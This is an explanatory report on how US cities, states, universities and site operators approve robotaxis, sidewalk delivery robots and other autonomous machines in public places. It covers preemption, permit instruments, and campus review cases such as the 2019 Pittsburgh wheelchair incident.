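# How Cities, Campuses and Site Operators Approve Autonomous Systems in Shared Public Places

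## What is being approved and who decides

Robotaxis, sidewalk delivery robots, driverless shuttles and security robots work in shared public places such as streets, footways, station platforms and hospital corridors. Most of the people around these machines are not customers and have not agreed to their presence, so somebody has to accept or refuse the machines on their behalf. A deployment means putting such a system into service among the public at a given place and for a given task. The approving body is whoever grants or refuses permission for the deployment, which may be a city, a campus, a higher authority such as a state, or a site operator. A site operator is an organisation that runs a place or service open to the public, such as an airport or a mall.

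Glendale, a city in the Los Angeles area, made a typical decision in September 2026, when its council approved a one-year pilot in which two companies may each run 30 delivery robots. The companies must first sign agreements on the rules, which will allow cancellation on 30 days' notice, with or without cause, as Butcher reported in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*. Two members, including the mayor, voted no. One supporter, Elen Asatryan, wanted the companies to respond faster when a robot breaks down.

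Even for a fleet as small as sixty robots, a council member would want to know how heavy and fast they are, which footways they will use and at what hours, and whether a wheelchair can get past one. The member would also ask whether a person steers each robot remotely or only helps when it gets stuck, how soon someone will collect one that breaks down, and whom an injured pedestrian should call. Other questions are whose insurance pays and what camera footage the company keeps. Before considering any of these, the city needs to know whether it has the legal authority to refuse.

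By July, Glendale's staff had met the delivery robot companies, reviewed neighbouring cities' rules and surveyed 38 businesses, according to Butcher's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*. Thirteen restaurants already used the robots and rated their usefulness at 7.5 out of 10. One of the companies, Serve Robotics, told the council about 20,000 deliveries since January 2025. Both figures measure demand, and neither comes with a count of collisions or blocked kerb ramps, which someone in a wheelchair would probably ask for first. The robots had been on the footways for well over a year before the council settled on any rules. Earlier in 2026, officials had wanted to halt the robots until they could learn who was running them, according to Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots*.

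### The machines

Sidewalk delivery robots, known in many laws as personal delivery devices, are small, slow machines that carry goods on footways. Coco Robotics' robots are about the size of a suitcase and travel at roughly 8 km/h (5 mph), according to HuffPost Greece's *Διανομή φαγητού με... ρομπότ στο Λος Άντζελες*. Avride's robots weigh about 150 pounds. Pennsylvania law allows delivery robots to travel at up to 12 mph on a sidewalk and 25 mph on a road, according to PhillyVoice's *More food delivery robots* (2026). DoorDash's robot, Dot, is large and fast for the category. It weighs 350 pounds, stands nearly five feet tall and has a top speed of 20 mph, according to Fortune (2025), and DoorDash intends it to use roads and bike lanes as well as sidewalks.

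Weight and speed together determine the energy a moving body brings to a collision. This energy is half the body's mass times the square of its speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy. The car in the last row is an example in round numbers, included for scale.

| Machine and speed | Energy of motion | Multiple of the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 150 lb delivery robot at 5 mph | 170 joules | 1 |
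| The same robot at 12 mph | 980 joules | 6 |
| 350 lb delivery robot at 20 mph | 6,300 joules | 37 |
| 4,000 lb car at 25 mph | 113,000 joules | 670 |

A permit written for "delivery robots" in general would therefore cover machines whose kinetic energy differs by a factor of nearly 40. Energy indicates only how hard a robot could hit someone. A robot stalled across a kerb ramp also does harm, by blocking people who need the ramp.

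A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers on ordinary streets with no human driver. Shuttles carry small groups, often for a public agency. Great Plains Institute's *Aligning Autonomous Vehicles with Sustainability Goals* describes a free shuttle in Atlanta that began a 12-month pilot in June 2026 and links a rail station with a trail. According to The Robot Report, California's 2026 rules let public bodies and universities run automated transit vehicles of up to 14,001 pounds. That is three and a half times the weight of the car in the table.

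Security robots patrol lobbies, office complexes and stations, where their cameras tend to matter more than their size. When New York's police tried robots on subway platforms in 2023, people could not see why the robots were better than fixed cameras, or what would happen to the footage. Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews describe the trial in *Make Room for Robots*, a 2026 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* on how cities can govern such machines.

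Robots run by general AI models are the newest autonomous systems in shared public places. On 3 December 2026 a humanoid with ChatGPT built in walked down Fifth Avenue in New York without hitting anyone. AFP's *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers* says ChatGPT helps with homework, but doesn't attribute the walking to it. In Hong Kong the company Galbot has opened three shops where a humanoid takes orders, fetches goods and talks with customers without remote control, according to The Standard's *Mainland embodied AI firm Galbot opens first autonomous retail stores in HK*. Models that can handle a wide range of tasks in unfamiliar places remain distant, according to Reuters' *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026), and the company it profiles is starting with shops, hotels and warehouses. If others do the same, landlords and hotel managers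 will have to judge these machines before most councils do. This will be awkward because a permit normally names a task, and general robots are sold on their ability to do many.

### Who decides, and who runs the fleet

Different officials decide for different cities. In Glendale it was the council. In Washington, DC, the transport department issues the permits, as it did for Serve and Coco (DDOT, *District Department of Transportation Issues Two Additional Permits for Personal Delivery Devices*). In Chicago a single alderman, Daniel La Spata, blocked the robots' expansion in his ward after an online survey drew about 500 responses, nearly 83% of them strongly opposed (Futurism, *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*). Residents chose whether to respond, so the percentage is better evidence of how strongly some of them felt than of what the whole ward thinks, but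 it was enough to decide the matter. The state may also have removed the city's power to regulate these machines altogether, which lawyers call preemption.

A campus has a simpler chain of command because the university controls the grounds and sets the rules there. Grubhub uses Avride's robots on about 25 American campuses. Site operators have similar control. The Great Plains Institute describes, for example, how San Francisco's airport admitted autonomous vehicles in a pilot with reporting duties and fixed pick-up and drop-off zones. This control ends at the property line, so a robot that leaves the campus to cross a public road may need permission from another authority as well.

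The site operator is easy to confuse with the deploying company, which puts the fleet into service and runs it, and official terms add to the confusion. LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* (2021), the rules of Los Angeles's transport department, uses "Operator" to mean the robot company, but in an airport contract the same word could also mean the airport. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's regulations for driverless vehicles, uses "manufacturer", which also covers a company that fits its technology to another company's car.

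A third party is often involved. In Philadelphia, Avride runs the robots, while customers order through Uber Eats and, soon, Grubhub. According to PhillyVoice, an Avride robot bumped a woman on a sidewalk in May, and she found it frustrating to try to report the incident. The company whose name a passer-by knows may not control the robot, so the approving body's agreement needs to bind the company that does.

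### How much the machine does by itself

An operating domain, which engineers call the operational design domain, is the set of places, hours, speeds, road types and weather in which the system is meant to work. In Arlington, Virginia, Avride spent the spring of 2026 mapping a two-mile radius (Egitto, 2026, *Self-driving delivery robots begin exploring the sidewalks of Arlington*). Service began in June, from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. (Egitto, 2026, *Self-driving robots start delivering Uber Eats orders in Arlington today*). Besides the area and hours, an operating domain should include the condition of the ground. *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (Tu) mentions robots stuck in snow and quotes a consultant on a 2021 pilot in four cities, who found that missing sidewalks, poor kerb ramps and bad maintenance were the biggest structural barriers.

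The company sets the operating domain, and the approving body can permit only part of it. In 2020, West Hollywood began with three robots for three months, in daytime only, each accompanied by a person (WEHOonline, 2024).

Companies also describe their systems by automation level. The scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels. At Levels 0 to 2 a human drives, with varying amounts of help. At Level 3 the system drives, but a human must take over on request. A Level 4 system does not need a human to take over while it stays inside its operating domain, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for Washington, DC, reports that most commercial deployments are at Level 4. An approving body can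 learn from the level whether a human or the system drives, but not how well the system drives. SAE also wrote the scale for motor vehicles on roadways, so Glendale's staff were working by analogy when they applied it to sidewalk robots.

When a Level 4 vehicle leaves its operating domain or suffers a serious fault, it has to reach what regulators call a minimal risk condition. California DMV defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Blocking the way is a separate risk, so a car stopped in a junction could arguably meet the definition while an ambulance waits behind it. For people nearby, this is an unplanned stop, meaning that a vehicle or robot is standing where it should be moving or out of the way. It may end only with retrieval, when a person or a tow truck removes the machine.

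Remote assistance is meant to prevent many of these stops. Staff at a distance advise a vehicle or robot that cannot resolve a situation by itself. California law separates them from remote drivers, who steer and brake in real time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the advisory kind. The staff of this robotaxi company answer requests from the cars and do not watch them continuously, and the driving software may reject the advice. In February 2026 about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000. That is one person for every 43 cars, so if more than about 2.3% of the fleet needed help at the same moment, some cars would have to wait. (The true margin is somewhat wider, since the whole fleet is unlikely to be out at once.)

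Seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their cars need help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that number, outsiders can't judge whether 70 people are enough. The line between advising and driving is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, and one US-based team at Waymo could move a stopped vehicle, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators have since found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that the software can't be relied on to reject all dangerous advice.

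Delivery robots vary even more in how much a human controls them, so a council can infer little about who is in control from the word "robot" alone. The City of Santa Monica's *Personal Delivery Devices* page defines them as devices whose movements a human operator actively controls. DoorDash's Dot, by contrast, cannot be remotely operated, according to road.cc's *Are 20mph autonomous delivery robots coming to a bike lane*.

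### Three questions for sorting the cases

Moe and Andrews propose that officials ask three questions about a robot: what kind of space it occupies, what kinds of interaction it creates, and what infrastructure it depends on. The questions are meant to help officials find out which existing rules apply and where there are none.

They distinguish four kinds of space: private interiors, semipublic places where an institution controls access, public rights-of-way such as streets, and airspace. Interactions range from one-to-one, as between a companion robot and its owner, through flows of strangers on a footway, to whole crowds in view of a robot's cameras. Infrastructure refers to how tightly the machine is coupled to other systems. A robot vacuum cleaner is loosely coupled, so only its owner notices when it fails.

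A hospital robot that carries medicines and linen between floors, for example, works in semipublic corridors, so one institution can write the rules, train the staff and withdraw the robot the same afternoon. It moves among nurses, who will learn how it behaves, and patients and visitors, who mostly won't. On the third question, a buyer could easily miss that such robots often run on the same Wi-Fi network as the patient records. Moe and Andrews class this as medium coupling and illustrate the danger with a 2016 cyberattack in Lappeenranta, Finland, which disabled the automation controllers of two apartment buildings and cut off the heating for about a week in below-freezing weather. The attack involved no robots, so it shows how a failure could spread through a shared network but not how likely that is.

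A robotaxi differs on every count. It operates on the public street, where a century of traffic law applies and no single landlord can send it away. It weighs as much as a car and moves among strangers who cannot give or withhold consent. It also depends on traffic signals, mobile networks, cloud computing and that small remote staff. The cars share the same software, so one outside event can stop many of them together, as a power cut in San Francisco did in December 2025. The approving body is admitting a fleet, and some of the risk exists only at that scale, so a test drive in a single car would not reveal it.

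The questions classify cases but don't give a council a standard for judging them, such as how many collisions are acceptable. The question about space also has several answers for Dot, which moves between road, bike lane and sidewalk.

### The order of an approval

Once a case has been sorted, reaching a decision takes seven steps. The approving body first establishes what power it has. FOX 13 News' *St. Petersburg City Council considers autonomous food delivery robots* reports that the council in St. Petersburg, Florida, decided to examine the scope of its own authority. The body then writes criteria for what the system must do and must never do. Next it asks for evidence that this system meets them in this place, which may include a safety case, the company's structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the evidence is good enough, the body allows a limited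 start, with few machines in a small area. It names who is accountable for the fleet, and it agrees on how incidents will be handled, including who answers the phone and how quickly someone retrieves a stuck machine. Finally, it reviews the permission on a date set in advance and widens, narrows or ends it. Glendale followed a different order. The robots arrived about a year and a half before the council's framework, and on the night of the September vote members were still arguing over how quickly a company must deal with a broken one.

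## What cities may decide, and by which legal instrument

Glendale's council could debate delivery robots because the city controls its sidewalks. It would have had no vote if the two companies had wanted to run robotaxis, because the state of California makes that decision.

Three levels of government share power over cars in the United States. The federal government, mainly through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulates vehicles and their equipment. States license drivers, register vehicles and write the traffic laws. Cities manage the kerb and maintain local streets, and their police do much of the everyday enforcement. Buckley and colleagues point out that software that drives a car could count as equipment, which is a federal matter, or as a driver, which is a state one. They found several bills in Congress but no federal law that settles the question, so most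 decisions about deployment have fallen to the states.

Many states deny their cities authority over automated vehicles. A table in the same study marks 17 states as preempting local authority as of about June 2023. California is not among them, but its cities have no say over robotaxis either, because state agencies issue the permits. A lawyer who searched only for a preemption clause would miss this. *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), a guide by the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO), therefore treats state-led permitting separately from the full preemption of Florida and Texas. Its third group is states, such as Washington and Illinois, that are still working out a framework and may give cities some authority. Illinois is also one of the 17 preempting states in the older table, so a state's current statute is a more reliable guide than a list.

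Cities generally have more control over footways. Pennsylvania's law on automated vehicles doesn't cover delivery robots, because the state counts them as pedestrians, according to its transport department (PennDOT, 2024). But even there, cities don't have full control, because the state sets the robots' speed limits statewide.

### Cities without a vote

Pennsylvania's preemption clause overrides every local ordinance, policy and rule relating to highly automated vehicles, according to Justia's *2023 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (2023). Cities keep their ordinary powers over traffic as long as they don't single out automated vehicles or place a special burden on them. Philadelphia could presumably close a street outside a school to all cars, but not to robotaxis alone.

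The state checks little itself. A company certifies its own vehicles on a form, and under *75 Pa. C.S. § 8507* the department must issue a certificate unless it rejects the form within 30 days. It may reject the form only on listed grounds, such as missing information. Once it has the certificate, the company must give the municipality ten days' written notice before it starts. According to PennDOT, if a vehicle later looks hazardous, only the state's transport secretary can ban it from the road.

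Ten days is little time to train a fire department, and Philadelphia's council tried to get its questions answered earlier. It invited Waymo, which had been testing in the city since July 2025, to a hearing on 12 May 2026. Waymo sent written testimony but no representatives. Its spokesman said that reopening the matter in the council "ignores the law", according to PhillyVoice (2026). This was a fair legal point, since the council had no approval to grant or refuse, but members still had no answers about ambulances, traffic tickets and the security of remote assistance. By October Waymo was still testing with drivers at the wheel and would not say when it would remove them, according to PhillyVoice's *After testing in Philly for more than a year, Waymo won't offer* (2026).

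Denver is in much the same position, except that it already has driverless cars. Waymo opened to the public there in September 2026 with 60 vehicles across 50 square miles. Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars* reports that the city can neither require a permit nor demand data, because a 2017 state law made automated driving a matter of statewide concern. The state's utilities commission had no application form for autonomous vehicles and licensed Waymo's cars as "luxury limousines". Waymo certified that its technology was safe by ticking a box, and no public official reviewed the claim. Denver can still fine the cars for parking and traffic offences.

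In California, two state agencies divide the decision. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless vehicle may use public roads, under regulations the state revised in April 2026. The California Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company operating it may carry paying passengers, and its review focuses on the company's passenger safety plan.

The DMV approved Waymo's expansion to more of the state in November 2025, and Waymo applied to the Commission in January. San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System protested. It feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolley tracks, and cited the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. It also argued that Waymo would harm the taxi trade, which the agency regulates, and that cities and counties should have a say.

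California Public Utilities Commission staff approved the expansion on 14 August 2026. The *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) barely addresses the merits of the protest. Staff could check only whether the passenger plan met existing rules. The DMV was responsible for safe driving, and local control belonged in a separate rulemaking. The protesting agency had therefore taken its most concrete worry, a car on the tracks, to a body that could not rule on it, months after the DMV had given its approval. Staff did ask Waymo in May how it protects riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its incident teams and procedures. San Mateo County and transport agencies in Los Angeles and San Francisco had also challenged an earlier expansion. The Commission rejected those challenges in *Draft Resolution TL-19150*, which it adopted in June 2024.

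San Diego's council could only pass a resolution, a formal statement of opinion that binds nobody. It did so on 14 September 2026, the month Waymo launched there, and Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous. The resolution asks the state for more local control, urges companies to keep out of bike lanes and asks the airport authority to ban autonomous vehicles. Waymo's policy manager called the resolution premature and said the company had trained nearly 300 local first responders, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*. Two months later, local officials were still pressing for control and could by then cite an incident at a San Diego trolley station, according to Murga's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026).

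### Minneapolis and St. Paul

Minnesota isn't in the 2023 table of state laws, which may be why Minneapolis felt free to legislate. On 1 October 2026 its council voted 7–6 for an ordinance called Workers Drive Minneapolis, which would have required robotaxi companies to get a city licence and put a human monitor in each car. According to FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles*, the monitor would have had to hold a driving licence, have immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, and earn the minimum wage. The rule was to take effect in October 2027.

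Robin Wonsley, who led the supporters, said the ordinance was about public safety and protecting immigrant workers' jobs from automation. Waymo called it "a de facto ban" and said none of the 15 other cities where it operates had such a law, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares*. Waymo had an obvious interest in calling it a ban, but the economics support that description, since a robotaxi with a paid person in the driver's seat loses most of its cost advantage over a taxi. Elizabeth Shaffer, a council member who voted no, objected that the sponsors had refused to wait for a full research report and said that residents, including disabled residents, wanted the choice.

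Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance the next day. In his letter, which FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026) quotes at length, he agreed that local governments should have a role in regulating robotaxis but objected that this ordinance ignored the operational problems a city should deal with, including kerb management, emergency response, insurance and data reporting. He also cited testimony from disabled people whose drivers had cancelled rides because of a wheelchair or a service animal.

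The attempt to override the mayor's veto got seven votes on 15 October, with five against, but needed nine, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Supporters promised to try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

The two arguments for the monitor call for different rules. The safety argument has some merit, because a person with a steering wheel could move a car that had stopped in front of an ambulance. A council mainly worried about safety could require monitors for the first months and drop them as the record improved. The jobs argument would still apply however good the record became, because the requirement itself provides the jobs. If the aim is to help drivers who lose work, a fee that pays for retraining would do so more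 directly and leave riders the choice that Shaffer wanted.

St. Paul, across the river, decided to study driverless cars before writing rules for them. On 14 October its council voted 7–0 to ask the planning commission for recommendations, with input from drivers, disability advocates and public safety officials. The study must cover job losses, emergency response, disability access, data and the city's own authority to license and regulate the cars, according to Mass Transit, a trade magazine. Studying first seems better than what Minneapolis did, which was to vote on its rule before its research was finished. The St. Paul council president did not rule out human monitors, but she did not want to prejudge the result, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*. Waiting does little harm while no company carries passengers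 in St. Paul. But the study has no deadline, so the cars could still arrive before the rules, as the robots did in Glendale.

### What each instrument can compel

A city with some authority must still choose a legal form for its decision. The form affects whom the decision binds, what the city can demand and how easily it can change the decision later.

| Instrument | What a city can compel with it | Where it stops |
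|---|---|---|
| Permit | Conditions on each machine or fleet, inspections, fines, suspension | The state may have taken away the power to require one |
| Pilot ordinance | A cap on numbers and a date when permission ends | The council must decide again when the pilot ends |
| Franchise or service agreement | Whatever the company will sign, including limits on data and an easy exit for the city | It binds only the companies that sign |
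| Business licence | Conditions on selling the service, such as staffing | Preemption can void it, as with a permit |
| Procurement contract | Detailed performance in a service the city pays for | It doesn't reach companies the city has not hired |
| Kerb and airport access | Where vehicles wait and pick up | It doesn't govern how they drive elsewhere |
| Fees and taxes | Money towards public costs | They change behaviour only if the rate depends on it |

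San Mateo County in California has one of the most demanding permit requirements. Its ordinance took effect on 29 October 2026 and covers mobile robots in shops and other businesses that serve the public in the county's unincorporated areas. National Law Review's *The Future Is Here!* (2026) lists the duties. A business needs a one-year permit for each robot at each location, and a trained supervisor must be on the premises whenever the robot works near customers, which would rule out a shop staffed only by a robot. If the business has reason to believe a robot has hurt someone, it must stop the robot and report the incident within five business days.

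The ordinance also covers jobs, but more flexibly than Minneapolis did. A business may replace workers with a robot if it moves them to equivalent roles, gives them 60 days' notice and severance pay, or pays the county a fee for job transition services.

San José's draft permit for delivery robots is much less demanding. Robots on footways and crossings could go no faster than 5 mph, and smaller ones would have to carry flags. Companies that broke the rules could face fines or lose their one-year permits. Coco and Serve had 35 robots between them in the city when officials presented the draft, according to San José Spotlight's *San Jose to develop regulations for delivery robots*. The draft doesn't cap the number of robots, but the city could withhold permits if it decided the number was getting too high. Companies would have to remove a frozen robot "within a reasonable amount of time".

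Both provisions are loose enough that the city and the companies could argue over what they require. Stated numbers of robots and minutes would be easier to enforce. The proposal was due before the council in September 2026, with permits to follow in late autumn or winter, but it is unconfirmed whether the council has adopted it.

Glendale and Culver City combined a one-year pilot with agreements that each company must sign. Under a permit, a city usually has to show that a company broke a condition before removing it. Glendale will only have to give 30 days' notice, so it could end the service simply because residents dislike it. Thirty days is too slow for emergencies, so a city would also want the power to suspend the robots immediately. Glendale's council voted before the agreements were written, so staff could still add the faster response to breakdowns that Elen Asatryan wanted.

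Culver City's council approved its pilot on 10 August 2026 by three votes to none, with two members recused. According to Martin-Straw (2026), in *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots*, the city clerk said the agreements would put strong emphasis on what data the robots may collect and who may receive it. A signed contract suits this kind of promise, since a company can agree to limits that a city might struggle to impose by ordinance. (Clauses on liability are a subject of their own.)

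Procurement gives a city the most detailed control, though only over what it buys. A transit agency that hires a driverless shuttle can specify the route, the response time and the payment it will withhold for poor service. It cannot set such terms for a robotaxi that stops at the same kerb, because the robotaxi company does not need a contract with the agency.

Even a preempted city has leverage when a company wants something from it. Robotaxi companies need depots to charge and store their cars, and NACTO suggests that cities use their authority over land use to obtain performance data in return for approving a site. Cities also have leverage at airports. Waymo wants to serve Denver's airport, which has allowed it to map the private roads there but has not approved a service. The city's transport department, by contrast, cannot refuse the same cars on the streets outside the airport.

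Fees are the last resort of a city that can't set conditions, and Philadelphia may soon test their limits. In October 2026 Councilmember Jim Harrity proposed a tax on services that machines perform in place of people. PhillyVoice's *Philly considers new tax on Uber Eats robots and Waymo driverless taxis* (2026) gives the rates as the greater of 5% or 50 cents for a robot delivery, and the greater of 5% or $1 for a robotaxi ride. The minimum applies to any delivery under $10 and any ride under $20, so short, cheap trips would be taxed most heavily relative to their price. The money would go towards free public transport for people on low incomes.

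A court might strike down the tax's charge on robotaxis, because state law overrides any local ordinance relating to highly automated vehicles and forbids cities to place special burdens on them. The charge on delivery robots is more likely to survive, because that law does not cover them.

### State control or local control

Waymo's main argument for state control, in its reply to San Diego's transit agency, was that local vetoes would create a patchwork of rules. This would be a practical problem even for a small service like Waymo's in Denver, which extends slightly into the neighbouring city of Lakewood. If each city decided for itself, the company would need two permissions, and the rules could change in the middle of a ride. Another argument for state control is that few councils employ anyone who can judge driving software, whereas a state can hire such people once for all its cities.

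The case for leaving approval to states because of their expertise depends on how well they review the vehicles. California's DMV must find that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk before it issues a permit. Colorado accepted a ticked box, and Pennsylvania's officials check a form. In those two states, preemption has moved the decision from cities to agencies that ask few questions, though some cities wanted to ask more.

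The case for local control is that city staff know where the markets and paving crews will be, and that cities pay for much of what goes wrong. In Denver, someone had moved a road closure sign, and a Waymo car treated it as the edge of the road and drove into a farmers market. Others have driven into paving works, including wet asphalt. NACTO reports that cities generally pay for robotaxi work from their general budgets and pull staff from other projects to do it. Minneapolis shows the risk of giving councils this power, since a majority there voted for a rule that would probably have kept robotaxis out altogether, partly for reasons unrelated to how they drive.

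Splitting the decision in two resolves much of this disagreement. Whether a car can drive safely is mostly the same question in Denver as in Lakewood, so the state can answer it for both, provided that it actually examines the evidence. The city has better information on questions that vary from place to place, such as where cars may wait, which streets are closed on market day and how fast a company must remove a stalled car. Human taxi drivers already cope with kerb rules that change at the city limits, and a company with digital maps should find this easier.

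Some countries give local government a say in the permit itself. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a service that resembles a taxi or private hire service can get its national permit only with the consent of the local licensing authority. In Germany, a federal authority approves the vehicle, and an authority designated under state law must approve the area where it will operate. In Japan, the prefecture's public safety commission decides, but it must first hear the views of the mayors concerned.

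San Diego's dispute would have gone differently under either the British or the Japanese rule. Under a Japanese-style rule, the mayor would have commented before the state decided. Instead, the council passed its resolution a month after the decision. A British-style rule could have let San Diego's transit agency refuse Waymo outright, because the agency regulates local taxis.

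## How campuses, airports, hospitals and other site operators approve

San Diego's council could only ask for a ban on autonomous vehicles at the airport, because the airport authority makes that decision. Most site operators have similar power over their own premises. They can refuse a machine without showing that it broke a rule and write almost any condition into a contract. A state law that stops cities from regulating delivery robots doesn't normally oblige a landlord to let them in. Stanford University's *Outdoor Robot Policy* (2020) lets the university withdraw its approval at any time and for any reason, whereas Glendale will have to give its robot companies 30 days' notice.

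When the University of Minnesota wanted six to ten robots to carry food from its student union to other campus buildings in 2024, it could not approve them alone. It had to apply for a city permit under a one-year pilot that Minneapolis's council had just approved, according to MPR News' *Robot delivery approved for the U of M campus* (2024).

Site operators also tend to have less technical help than cities and face less public scrutiny. At a university, the people who review a request usually work in risk management, parking or dining, though the university may employ robotics professors. A campus can approve a fleet by email, without the public debate and vote that Glendale's council had to hold. The contract can also be hard to find. When a member of the public asked the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, for its agreements with Starship Technologies, whose robots worked on its campus, the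 university replied that it had none. Its caterer, Aramark, had a contract with Grubhub, and Grubhub had an agreement with Starship, according to Ferguson's *Starship delivery robot reports/contracts* (2024).

### A campus approval, office by office

At Stanford, a company or the department sponsoring it first sends a written request to the university's transport office. The request must cover the robot's routes and hours, any revenue it will generate, past collisions and fires, pending lawsuits, what the robot records, and who can see the recorded data. Transport and public safety staff then walk the proposed routes. If either office finds a safety problem with no easy fix, the request fails, and the decision is final.

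A request that passes earlier screening goes to a committee that includes risk management, business affairs and the office of the provost, the university's chief academic officer. The provost or a delegate then decides. The robot must be safe and legal, fit the university's mission, respect people's privacy and not interfere with teaching, research or other activities. The university hospitals' facilities managers must also agree if the robot will operate on land leased to the hospitals or within a quarter of a mile of it. The company needs general liability insurance that covers at least $2 million per incident and includes the university in the policy.

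This order makes sense because the people who would respond to a collision can stop the request before anyone weighs the benefits of the service. Walking the routes also matters. Campus ID News reports that researchers who studied pedestrian and cyclist safety around the robots at Northern Arizona University called for more deliberate decisions about where robots go.

Purdue University has a lighter process. Under its *Autonomous Technology Device Procedure* (2019), the risk management office brings in the police, facilities staff and others. The group tries to reach a consensus, but risk management makes the final decision. Applicants fill in the *Request for Use of Autonomous Technology Devices at Purdue Facilities* at least 30 days before they want to start. Its 13 questions cover speed, weight, fuel and the number of machines, but not cameras, insurance, past incidents or wheelchair access.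 Reviewers can request more information.

Neither university lists its disability office among the reviewers, though both allow additional reviewers. Stanford requires applicants to describe their precautions for people with physical limitations, but a wheelchair user could answer that question better than the company. A complete campus review would involve at least six offices.

| Office | What it should check | A weakness to look for |
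|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Insurance, past incidents, pending claims | The policy doesn't cover the university |
| Disability services | Kerb ramps, passing space, where robots wait, whether disabled customers can collect an order | Staff first see the robots after launch |
| Police | Crossings, emergency routes, access to footage | The company investigates its own incidents |
| Facilities | Storage, charging, doors, closed paths | Nobody tells the company about building works |
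| Privacy and IT | What the cameras record, who sees it, which network the robots use | The first rule on footage comes after a crime |
| Dining | Demand, hours, quality of service | Staff measure success only in deliveries |

### The pause at the University of Pittsburgh

The University of Pittsburgh consulted people before Starship's robots began test runs there in October 2019. A community group hosted a meeting in August where residents could question the company, according to TribLive, and the university said it had worked with city officials and accessibility advocates. But within weeks of the first test runs, a wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, said a robot had blocked her on a sidewalk, according to The Spoon's *Starship's robots pulled from University of Pittsburgh after accessibility incident*.

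On Monday 21 October, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue when she found a robot waiting in the kerb ramp she needed to get off the road. She wrote on Twitter that it had trapped her in the street. Less than two hours later, the university announced that it had paused the tests, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). A second wheelchair user, Heather Tomko, said she had been unable to get past a robot in the middle of a sidewalk the same day. She also said the robots were several feet below her reach, so she could not have used the service.

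Starship changed its account the next day. In the morning it apologised and blamed a mapping error, because its robots are supposed to wait behind the ramp. By late evening, after reviewing the robot's video, it had issued a new statement that left out the apology and said Ackerman had travelled "past the robot without stopping" (Moss, *Food robot testing has resumed*). This doesn't refute her complaint, since she could have squeezed past without stopping and still been in danger from traffic. Starship also changed its map to leave more room at that junction, which suggests the robot had been waiting in a bad place.

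The tests resumed at noon on Friday, four days after the pause. Besides the new map, the university announced that people would again supervise the robots during tests. It set no launch date. Starship said it was reviewing other crossings and would talk to Ackerman and other local wheelchair users. It would have been better to try out the new waiting position with them before the restart.

Starship had already tested its robots with Guide Dogs, Disability Rights UK and the Royal National Institute for the Blind. Trials with these British organisations could not have revealed a mapping error at a junction in Pittsburgh, but a walk along the route with a local wheelchair user might have. The dispute over the video also suggests that the contract should give the university the right to see a robot's footage after a complaint, so that it doesn't depend on the company's description.

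### When the approver is also the customer

The University of North Carolina at Charlotte had no contract with Starship either; its caterer, Compass, did. Internal emails reported in 404 Media's *‘Student Should Have a Healthy-Looking BMI’* describe problems after the robots arrived in March 2023. Some took 10 to 15 minutes to cross a street because they could not press the button for the walk signal. University staff asked the campus police to make the signals change automatically. In April a robot was stuck at the police station for more than three hours. In May another entered a work zone by passing under caution tape that workers had hung about three feet up.

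A walk along the routes before launch would probably have revealed the problem with the buttons. Handling the work zone required a routine for facilities staff to tell the company about every closed path. The university also lacked information. Starship refused its request for operating data, citing intellectual property, and under the company's incident guide, Starship's own safety team would lead any investigation.

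Compass's main complaint was that it had too few robots. It wrote to Starship that it was missing sales to a "captured" market of nearly 7,000 residents, many with money on their meal plans, and asked for as many robots as the campus could house. It is reasonable for a caterer to want more sales, but Compass also held the contract. It was therefore best placed to press Starship over a safety problem, yet would have lost income if the service were suspended.

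Many site operators have a conflict of interest because they choose the robot, help run the service and then judge whether it is safe enough to continue. Being the customer does help them oversee it, since they can withhold payment and their staff see the machines every day. But a manager who has promoted a service and perhaps paid for a charging hub will be slow to treat a near miss as a reason to stop. The obvious remedy is to let an office with no share in the revenue suspend the service on its own authority. Stanford already lets its public safety department veto a service at the start, and could also let it stop one that is running.

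The buyer may also count the wrong incidents. In September 2023, a driver in Charlotte hit a student and broke several bones in her face. He told police he had been watching the delivery robots in case they drove into the road. No robot touched anyone, so a log of robot collisions would have omitted the crash.

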